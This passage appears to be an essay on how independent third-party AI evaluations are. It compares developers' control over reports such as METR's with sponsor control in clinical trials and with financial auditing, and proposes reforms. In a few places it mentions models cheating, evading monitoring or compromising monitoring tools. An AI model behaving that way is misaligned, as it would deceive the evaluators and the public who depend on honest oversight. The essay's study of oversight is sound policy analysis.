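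Surprise checks like those in Gujarat could be added at moderate cost. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, or reread the logs if the developer no longer ran that version. This would catch an omitted failure or a wrong score more reliably than it would catch overly mild wording. The Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI until someone has tried such checks, and the main demand might be on the time of the few people qualified to do them.

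## Sponsor control over publication in clinical trials

Drug companies pay for many clinical trials that academics run. The company, called the *sponsor*, usually supplies the drug, and the academics recruit patients and collect data at their hospitals. A contract settles who owns the data and who may publish. Academics need publications for their careers, while the company wants regulators to approve its product and doctors to prescribe it.

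The evidence on how contracts affect publication is much better in medicine than in AI. Researchers have read hundreds of trial plans and compared published results with those that companies gave to a regulator.

### Betty Dong's thyroid study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories asked Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with three competing products. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, and both Flint and Dong expected it to do best. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997) describes the dispute that followed. Rennie was a deputy editor of JAMA, the medical journal that eventually published Dong's paper.

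Dong's contract forbade her to publish the data "without written consent from Flint Laboratories". By the end of 1990 she had found that all four products were equivalent. Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. Two university investigations found only minor problems. In their paper, Dong's team estimated that switching to the cheaper products could save $356 million a year. JAMA accepted the paper and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date because the university had told her it would not defend the authors if Boots sued.

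An earlier university lawyer had told Betty Dong that the clause letting Boots block publication was improper but unlikely to cause trouble, since such contracts had never stopped a publication. By 1995 the university had a new lawyer, and Boots was about to sell its drug business for $1.4 billion. METR's informal understanding with OpenAI has the same weakness, because a company that has never used its veto may still use it when a bad finding threatens a large sale.

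Company employees then published Dong's data, without acknowledging her team, in a reanalysis that favoured Synthroid. The company's new owner stopped opposing publication of her paper in November 1996, after the Wall Street Journal had exposed the dispute and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found that the company's promotion of Synthroid broke the law. The FDA also noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. JAMA published her paper in 1997 with its content unchanged, more than six years after the study ended.

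The company's president said he had stopped a flawed study that would have endangered patients. Rennie was involved in the dispute, so his account is not neutral, but the university's investigations and JAMA's expert review support Rennie's account of the study's quality.

UCSF resisted more firmly a few years later. In September 2000, Immune Response began a $7 million legal action against the university over a paper reporting negative findings on the company's experimental AIDS vaccine. The researchers had refused to let the company insert its own statistical analyses. The case ended after the university argued in a counterclaim that the contract allowed the researchers to publish. But the company had withheld some of the data, so the researchers had an incomplete record even though they were free to publish.

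### Nancy Olivieri's warning to patients

Nancy Olivieri treated hereditary blood diseases at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. She was testing deferiprone, a drug made by Apotex that removes excess iron from patients who need regular blood transfusions. In 1996 she identified a risk and wanted to tell her patients. Apotex stopped the trials and threatened legal action.

The hospital's research ethics board agreed that Olivieri should disclose the risk. According to Schafer (2020), she followed the board's instructions and informed her patients and the regulators. When she later found signs of progressive liver damage, Apotex sent further legal warnings. She published her findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998 (Shuchman, 2002).

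It is less clear that her contracts supported the threats. Schafer cites a 1993 contract that prohibited disclosure to anyone without Apotex's permission. According to a column published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), the trials in which she found the risk had no confidentiality clause, although another of her contracts with Apotex did. Both accounts could be right if Apotex was relying on a clause from a different trial. Even if the contracts did not support the threats, a researcher without her own lawyer might have stayed silent.

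CAUT's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (2001) warned that many Canadian institutions still had the inadequate policies that had led to the dispute. CAUT represents university teachers and had already taken positions on parts of the case, but the committee's members had insisted on independence. CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* covers Olivieri's later exoneration.

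The ethics board gave Olivieri an official reason to speak, which an AI evaluator's employee would usually lack. But the board could not stop Apotex from ending the trials, and a developer can similarly end an evaluator's access.

### How common the restrictions were

Clauses like Dong's were common. *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols (the detailed plans that researchers submit to an ethics committee) of 44 Danish trials from 1994–95. In 22 trials, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 had other restrictions. None of the published reports mentioned these terms.

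The researchers also examined 44 protocols from 2004. Of these, 61% provided for the sponsor's ownership or approval, and 32% had other restrictions, according to the blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reports that a national drug industry body later accused the researchers of scientific misconduct. Another team's work makes it unlikely that the accused researchers' main finding was a mistake.

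*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) covers 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved them between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave a company the right to reject a manuscript or at least review it. The wording was often too vague to tell which, so the 86% includes an unknown number of protocols that only let the company comment.

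The resulting articles seldom disclosed these rights. The team compared 268 published trials with their protocols and found that 197 articles (74%) did not mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained a restriction.

Kasenda and colleagues could not measure how often companies used their rights to block or change an article. They found articles for 61% of the trials with restrictions and 72% of those without. This gap is weak evidence that restrictions reduce publication, because only 39 trials were explicitly unrestricted and most of those had academic sponsors.

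US medical schools claimed to be stricter. Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 107 of them, and about 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish. According to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*, 93% would refuse a contract that kept researchers from publishing negative results. These answers are compatible with the European and Canadian figures, since a school could refuse a veto and still allow a review. They describe only what administrators said they would accept, and a sponsor that wanted a veto could look for one of the remaining schools.

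Some researchers do not know what they have signed. Dong had assumed that her clause was routine. *Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials* reports on a survey in which 376 investigators had signed contracts for industry-funded trials. Of these, 56% said all their contracts had restrictive confidentiality clauses, and 19% were not sure.

### Antidepressant trials in journals and in the FDA's files

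Companies that want to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials, including failures. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared these results with what doctors could read about 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
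|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared to be positive, but the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The published articles exaggerated the drugs' benefit by 32% overall. Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had failed to give a clearly positive result, which is more extreme selective publication than in the invented example of 100 evaluations. Favourable articles were also unreliable, since 11 of the 48 described trials that the FDA did not consider positive.

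Some of the missing trials were published only in articles that combined several trials, which often hid their individual results. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* covers the same 74 trials and finds that 32 had no article of their own. Combined articles included data from 23 of these, but readers could find a trial's own result on the main question in only 22% of cases. A system card that combines several evaluators' findings in one reassuring paragraph could hide a bad result in the same way.

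Turner and colleagues could not tell whether journals had rejected the missing papers or sponsors and authors had failed to submit them. The figures therefore do not show how much of the damage came from restrictive contracts.

### The reforms, in order

The first major reform came from leading journals. In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that authors would have to disclose the sponsor's role in a study. Many member journals would also ask the responsible author to sign a statement that they had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. Editors could refuse a paper if the sponsor controlled publication. This put pressure on companies as well as academics, because an article in a leading journal helps sell a drug.

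Few contracts met the new standard at first. *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE* describes a survey that officials at 108 US medical schools answered between November 2001 and January 2002. At the median school, only 1% of agreements guaranteed that authors would have access to all the data from a trial at several hospitals. For schools that coordinated such trials, the figure was 50%, according to Duke Health. Because the survey began only weeks after the announcement, it shows how much had to change rather than whether the rule worked.

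The second reform made it harder to hide a trial. In 2004 the ICMJE announced that its journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it publicly before it began. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, had existed since 2000, but companies had been slow to use it. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that registrations rose by 73% in five months in 2005. A register entry also states the trial's main outcome, so readers can see if the published paper emphasises a different one.

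The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required companies to report the results of many trials in a public database, normally within a year of completion. Results could then become public even if no journal accepted them and no academic was free to write about them. A 2016 rule extended this requirement to trials of products that the FDA had not approved.

Universities also limited how long a sponsor could review a manuscript. The University of California allowed at most 30 days for comments and another 60 if the company wanted to file a patent application. That policy failed to protect Dong because the university did not require central review of such contracts until 1993, five years after she signed hers. In 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals agreed not to sign contracts that let sponsors suppress or censor results.

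### Compliance after the reforms

Publication of unfavourable results improved, at least for antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of those accurately. Journals also reported seven of the other 15 accurately (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). Six remained unpublished, and two appeared only in a combined article with a positive message.

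The researchers' list of trials also suggests that registration helped. All 22 trials with a registry number appeared in a journal in some form, but only two of the eight without one did. Those eight may have been older, from a time when companies published fewer failures. The sample is also small, and the researchers acknowledge that lawsuits and public criticism could have produced much of the improvement without new rules.

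Enforcement was weak. By the time of the 2022 study, companies and other sponsors had accrued more than $5 billion in uncollected fines under the 2007 law. Journals that required registration still published many trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

The contracts seem to have changed less than the publication record. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) studied 42 Danish trials with industry involvement from 2012–13. Companies restricted publication in 29 of the 32 trials they fully sponsored. Sponsors could delay publication in 21 of the 42 trials, and in 13 the investigators had to follow the sponsor's comments on a manuscript. None of the patient consent documents mentioned the restrictions. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the protocols,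 so they could not share their detailed data.

The Danish and American samples cover different trials, so the comparison is rough. Registration and the reporting law can make a result public whatever the contract says, and the comparison suggests that they may have done more for readers than the attempt to give authors better terms.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Like drug companies, AI developers control access to the product and benefit from a reassuring report. METR has acknowledged a worry about future access, which also has a counterpart in medicine. Rennie suspected that some of Dong's colleagues gave her little support because they feared sponsors would move to friendlier universities or commercial testing firms.

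Turner and colleagues could find the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA had the results of all of them, but nobody holds a complete set of AI evaluations. The EU's AI Office will receive some evaluators' reports, but only as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

Misleading AI reports are also harder to detect than misleading trial reports. A drug trial has a main outcome, chosen in advance, and the FDA can check whether the drug did better than a placebo on that measure. Judgements about an AI developer's safeguards seldom have such a clear test, so even an outsider who had every draft might struggle to tell which reports had presented a negative finding as a positive one.

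Delaying publication does more damage in AI than in drug trials. Dong's paper was still useful in 1997 because doctors were still prescribing the drugs she had tested. GPT‑6 Astra came out less than three months after METR's report on GPT‑5.6 Sol. A 90-day review, the longest the University of California allows, could therefore have delayed that report until OpenAI had a new flagship model.

Drug companies also have a weaker safety argument for secrecy than AI developers do. An AI evaluation may include a working jailbreak or advice on making a pathogen, whereas nobody can use the finding that a pill works no better than its competitors to hurt people.

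Clinical trials have another ethical basis for disclosure, because patients accept risks partly so that others can learn from the results. Most AI evaluations have no volunteers who take such risks. The people who use a model after its release have a similar interest in the disclosure of known dangers, but no ethics board represents them when a developer and an evaluator agree on a contract.

### Which reforms could transfer

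| Medical reform | Version for AI evaluation | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement of authors' control | Each report says who could block or change it and who decided to publish | Permission to disclose those contract terms |
| Limit on review time | The developer has ten working days, with extra time only for flaws that attackers could exploit | A contract clause |
| Registration before the study | A sealed entry lists the main questions and becomes public later | A trusted registrar and a penalty for not registering |
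| Mandatory reporting of results | A short public result for every completed evaluation, including those of cancelled models | A law, an agency that enforces it and an exception for hazardous details |
| Full results sent to a regulator | A government institute receives every evaluator's unredacted report | A legal duty that overrides confidentiality clauses, and secure storage |

A limit on review time, after which the evaluator may publish, would be the easiest measure to adopt because a developer and an evaluator could agree on it immediately. The one-week notice in METR's 2026 pilot suggests that a short period can work even for a long report.

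A signed statement about publication rights would also be easy to provide, but someone should be able to check it, because 18 medical articles wrongly suggested that their authors were free to publish. Researchers discovered those errors because ethics committees had kept the trial protocols. AI developers and evaluators could deposit their publication clauses with a university or a government institute, so that researchers could count how many agreements allow a veto without any technical secrets being revealed.

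Getting AI evaluations registered would need stronger pressure. Drug companies registered their trials in large numbers only when leading journals made registration a condition of publication. AI evaluators can publish on their own websites, which is faster but leaves no editor to turn away an unregistered study. The best-known evaluators could jointly refuse to do unregistered work, and a government could accept only registered evaluations as evidence of compliance with safety laws.

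Requiring that a regulator receive every evaluation report would be the most useful reform for measuring selective publication, and probably the hardest to get. Developers would worry about leaks, and some evaluators might write more cautiously if every draft could reach the government. The requirement could therefore cover only final, unredacted reports. After a few years, researchers could compare those reports with the public versions, as Turner and colleagues did with antidepressant trials.

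None of these reforms would pay an evaluator's legal bills. Dong withdrew a paper that JAMA had already accepted when her university would not defend her. A small nonprofit in the same position would need insurance, a legal defence fund or the developer's written promise not to sue over a report that followed the agreed rules.

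## Whether a report vetted by the developer counts as independent evidence

How independent an evaluation is of the developer depends on who chose the evaluator, who paid, who set the questions, who controlled access, who decided the conclusions, and who controlled publication. A report can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

### The parts of independence

METR's report on GPT‑5.6 Sol is a mixed case. METR took no fee, ran its own tests and wrote its own conclusions, but OpenAI chose METR and controlled its access, and the text needed OpenAI's approval.

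An evaluator that lacks one part of independence can lose much of the benefit of the others. The researchers who tested Immune Response's AIDS vaccine were free to publish but did not have all the data. An evaluator that has full access and forms its own opinions but has no right to publish is in effect a private adviser to the developer.

Developers have mostly chosen their own evaluators, which experts have called a concern, as CNA reported. In other fields, the party being examined is sometimes separate from the party that commissions the examination. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* describes ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than financial accounts. The standard distinguishes the party responsible for what is being examined from the party that commissions the work, which may be a regulator. When OpenAI invites METR to test an OpenAI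 model, OpenAI fills both roles.

Control over the questions can also be partial. OpenAI asks outside teams that measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding tool. This is reasonable because a poor setup can make a model look weaker than it is. But a developer's advice on method still shapes the result, so readers should know about it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic mean by independence

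OpenAI says outside assessment protects against "self-confirmation". It says that evaluators use their own methods and their pay never depends on the results, but that OpenAI approves what they publish. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) similarly lists "methodological independence" among the benefits of outside assessment. A team with its own tests can catch a mistake that all of the developer's tests share, but having its own tests helps much less against a developer that wants to hide something.

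According to Clubic, Anthropic has four requirements for third-party evaluation: expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. It defines independence as owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded team does not fully meet this definition because it works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's hardware. Anthropic's entry-level evaluators do not meet the publication requirement. None of the four requirements covers who chooses the evaluator.

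Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Regulators send the examiners, and banks must let them in. The examiners' reports are also generally confidential, so bank examination is a better model for access than for informing the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic aimed to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

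### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. The developer could have blocked an adverse report.
2. Readers cannot see whether it blocked or changed one.
3. Therefore the publication of a favourable report shows little.

The conclusion does not follow merely from the developer's power to block a report. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The table uses invented rates to show how much a favourable report should change that estimate.

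| Kind of evaluation | Safe models that get a favourable report | Dangerous models that get one | Chance of danger after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep access, free to publish | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Deep access, developer blocks every adverse report | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Deep access, half of adverse reports softened until they look favourable | 95% | 55% | 37% |
| Public access only, free to publish, half of the dangers missed | 90% | 50% | 36% |

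Softening adverse reports makes a favourable report less trustworthy, but blocking them does not, as in the earlier example of 100 evaluations. The sceptic must therefore make the stronger claim that the developer's power leads evaluators to write favourable reports on models they consider dangerous.

### Could the developer have blocked the conclusion?

One reply to the sceptic is that Anthropic's October terms with METR let Anthropic veto the disclosure of secrets but not conclusions. However, EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories it may redact. If Anthropic classified a conclusion as a secret, METR could object publicly but could not restore the passage.

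OpenAI had wider power over the GPT‑5.6 Sol report, but that power probably did not extend to the time-horizon estimates, because they depended on a model that was soon public. METR also concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That conclusion relied partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, and OpenAI could have blocked it if those scores were not public. The sceptic's first premise is therefore more plausible for this reassuring conclusion than for the time-horizon estimates.

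### Can readers see what the developer changed?

METR told readers that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions or tone of its report. The usual argument for trusting such a statement is that an evaluator would risk its reputation by lying, since former employees or old drafts could expose the lie.

An evaluator's reputation is a good reason to believe its explicit statements, but it protects readers much less against softening that nobody can detect. Reputation has also failed as a safeguard in larger professions, such as accounting. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's biggest accounting firms when it approved the accounts of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Andersen did not survive the scandal.

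So the second premise is partly true. Readers can often learn whether a developer demanded changes, if the contract lets the evaluator tell them, but seldom what the evaluator would have written if it had not needed the developer's cooperation.

### Can a vetted report still be more informative?

A report softened during the developer's review may still contain more information than an unvetted report based on limited access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. They also think it can help evaluators work more independently, presumably because evaluators who can check things themselves rely less on the developer for answers.

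In the case of GPT‑5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI told METR about internal incidents that a researcher with an ordinary account would not have known about. METR wrote that traditional testing before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

In the invented example, the vetted report based on deep access and the unvetted report based on public access are almost equally informative, so a small change in the amount of softening could change which one is better evidence. Nobody has measured either rate for AI evaluations, so reasonable people can disagree about the sceptic's conclusion.

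The argument is much stronger against treating these reports as oversight, because oversight would mean that the public could count on hearing about a serious problem. METR warns that its Sol evaluation was not "robust formal oversight". It still supported the exercise, because a pilot lets both sides work out, without the friction of a formal oversight relationship, how evaluations should run.

The sceptic's argument largely does not apply to adverse findings. When METR wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, readers had no reason to suspect that Anthropic had pressed for that criticism.

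### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how thoroughly an auditor has checked a developer. A higher level means the auditor took less on trust. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know this work well but also stand to benefit from more of it.

| Level | What the auditor does | Example of a supported conclusion | What the auditor cannot rule out |
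|---|---|---|---|
| AAL‑1 | Spends weeks or a few months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL‑2 | Spends months gathering direct evidence and repeats some of the company's own tests | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
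| AAL‑3 | Has access for years and may examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring tools |
| AAL‑4 | Verifies continuously, including by inspecting hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL‑1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL‑2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL‑1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL‑2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered AAL‑3 very difficult and AAL‑4 infeasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL‑1 audits.

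METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic probably falls between the two lowest levels on this scale. It resembles AAL‑2 in its length and its use of internal documents and interviews, but METR relied heavily on Anthropic's own data.

The levels describe how much the auditor knows, so an auditor could do AAL‑2 work and still need the developer's approval to publish. Brundage and colleagues therefore add rules for reviewing the draft. The developer may correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions, but may not steer those conclusions. Where appropriate, the final record includes the developer's objections and the auditor's replies. The developer may publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair, and an arbitrator settles disputes over redactions.

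They also warn that an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the company. A developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot and a riskier internal model that the auditor never examined. A higher assurance level reduces this problem only if the audit covers more of the company.

### How financial auditors handle drafts and missing evidence

A company's management writes its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. The company pays the auditor, so in that respect a financial auditor is less independent than METR. At companies listed in the United States, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, which gives management less control over the choice.

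Management can discuss the auditor's findings before publication, and often must, because it may need to correct the accounts. US standards also require the auditor to discuss a draft of its report with the board's audit committee. Neither management nor the committee has a right to approve the auditor's opinion. If management refuses to correct a serious error, the auditor states publicly that the accounts are misstated. US rules forbid directors and officers to coerce or mislead the auditor.

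A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor. It also has to file a letter from the auditor stating whether it agrees with the company's account. METR's 2026 pilot, by contrast, allowed participants to leave without any announcement.

Auditing standards are stricter about evidence that management keeps from the auditor. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, the auditor first asks management to lift the restriction, then takes the matter to the board if management refuses. If an undetected error could be material but limited to one area, the auditor issues a *qualified opinion*, which explains what the auditor could not check. If undetected errors could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor withdraws or issues a *disclaimer*, a statement that it cannot give an opinion. Under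 the US standard, AS 3105, the auditor should ordinarily issue a disclaimer when the client imposes a significant restriction.

Brundage and colleagues cite both standards to argue that AI auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That goes somewhat further than the standards do, because an adverse inference treats the refusal as evidence of a problem, while a disclaimer means that the auditor does not know whether there is one.

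For its November 2026 study, METR had limited access to evidence and could publish only a redacted report. A financial auditor would worry more about the limited access. Readers of an audit opinion do not see the auditor's working papers, but they usually accept this because the auditor followed detailed public standards, faces inspections and can be sued for negligence. AI evaluators have much weaker safeguards of this kind, so readers lose more when a developer removes evidence from a report.

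Financial auditing has also failed badly despite its rules. Auditors approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Brundage and colleagues use Enron and Wirecard to illustrate the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it pays more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI auditors might find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier developers.

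### Which claims each kind of report can support

The table compares three kinds of work by METR, which keeps the evaluator constant while the terms change.

| | Approval required: GPT‑5.6 Sol | Redaction only: embedded team at Anthropic | No company involvement: DeepSeek‑R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose METR | OpenAI | Anthropic | METR itself |
| Who paid | METR's donors; OpenAI supplied model access | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies hardware and offices | METR's donors |
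| Who set the questions | METR | Mostly METR | METR |
| Who controlled access | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nobody, once the model was downloadable |
| Who decided the conclusions | METR, by informal understanding | METR | METR |
| Who controlled publication | OpenAI | METR, apart from Anthropic's redactions | METR |

A report that needs the developer's approval can support specific claims about what the evaluator observed, such as a score under stated conditions or an example of cheating. This evidence is strongest when the finding is unfavorable to the developer, or when outsiders can repeat the test on the released model. The report gives weaker support to a general claim that the model is safe, and no support to the claim that the evaluator would have warned the public if the model were unsafe.

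If the developer can redact the report but not otherwise change it, readers can treat the overall judgement as the evaluator's own. Such a report can support claims such as "METR examined Anthropic's safeguards and considers the risk low." It can also support some claims about internal models and company practices, which no outside test could examine. Readers cannot check the reasoning where the developer has removed the evidence, and the judgement does not cover anything the developer withheld from the evaluator.

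A report written without company involvement can support claims about how the public version of a model behaves, and anyone with the same access can try to prove it wrong. If the report demonstrates a danger, that evidence is convincing whatever the developer thinks of it, but failing to find one is weaker evidence because a tester with deeper access might have succeeded. The report also cannot establish what the developer knew before release or how it uses its models internally.

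### Questions to ask of any evaluation report

1. Who chose the evaluator, and can the developer replace it next time?
2. Who paid for the work, and did the developer provide anything else of value, such as free model use?
3. What claim did the evaluator set out to test, and did the developer exclude any topics?
4. Which version of the model did the evaluator test, and with what safeguards, tools and budget? In a simulated cyberattack test by the UK's AISI that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising. A low score may therefore reflect a small budget.
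5. What access did the evaluator request but not receive?
6. Which facts did the evaluator check, and which did it accept from the developer?
7. Who could change or stop the text, on what grounds, and by what deadline?
8. Did comments or redactions affect any conclusion, and was the evaluator free to tell readers if they did?
9. Has this evaluator published an adverse finding about this developer under the same terms?
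10. Could someone else repeat the test? Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, points out that this may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes.
11. Has the developer changed the model, its safeguards or its tools since the evaluation?
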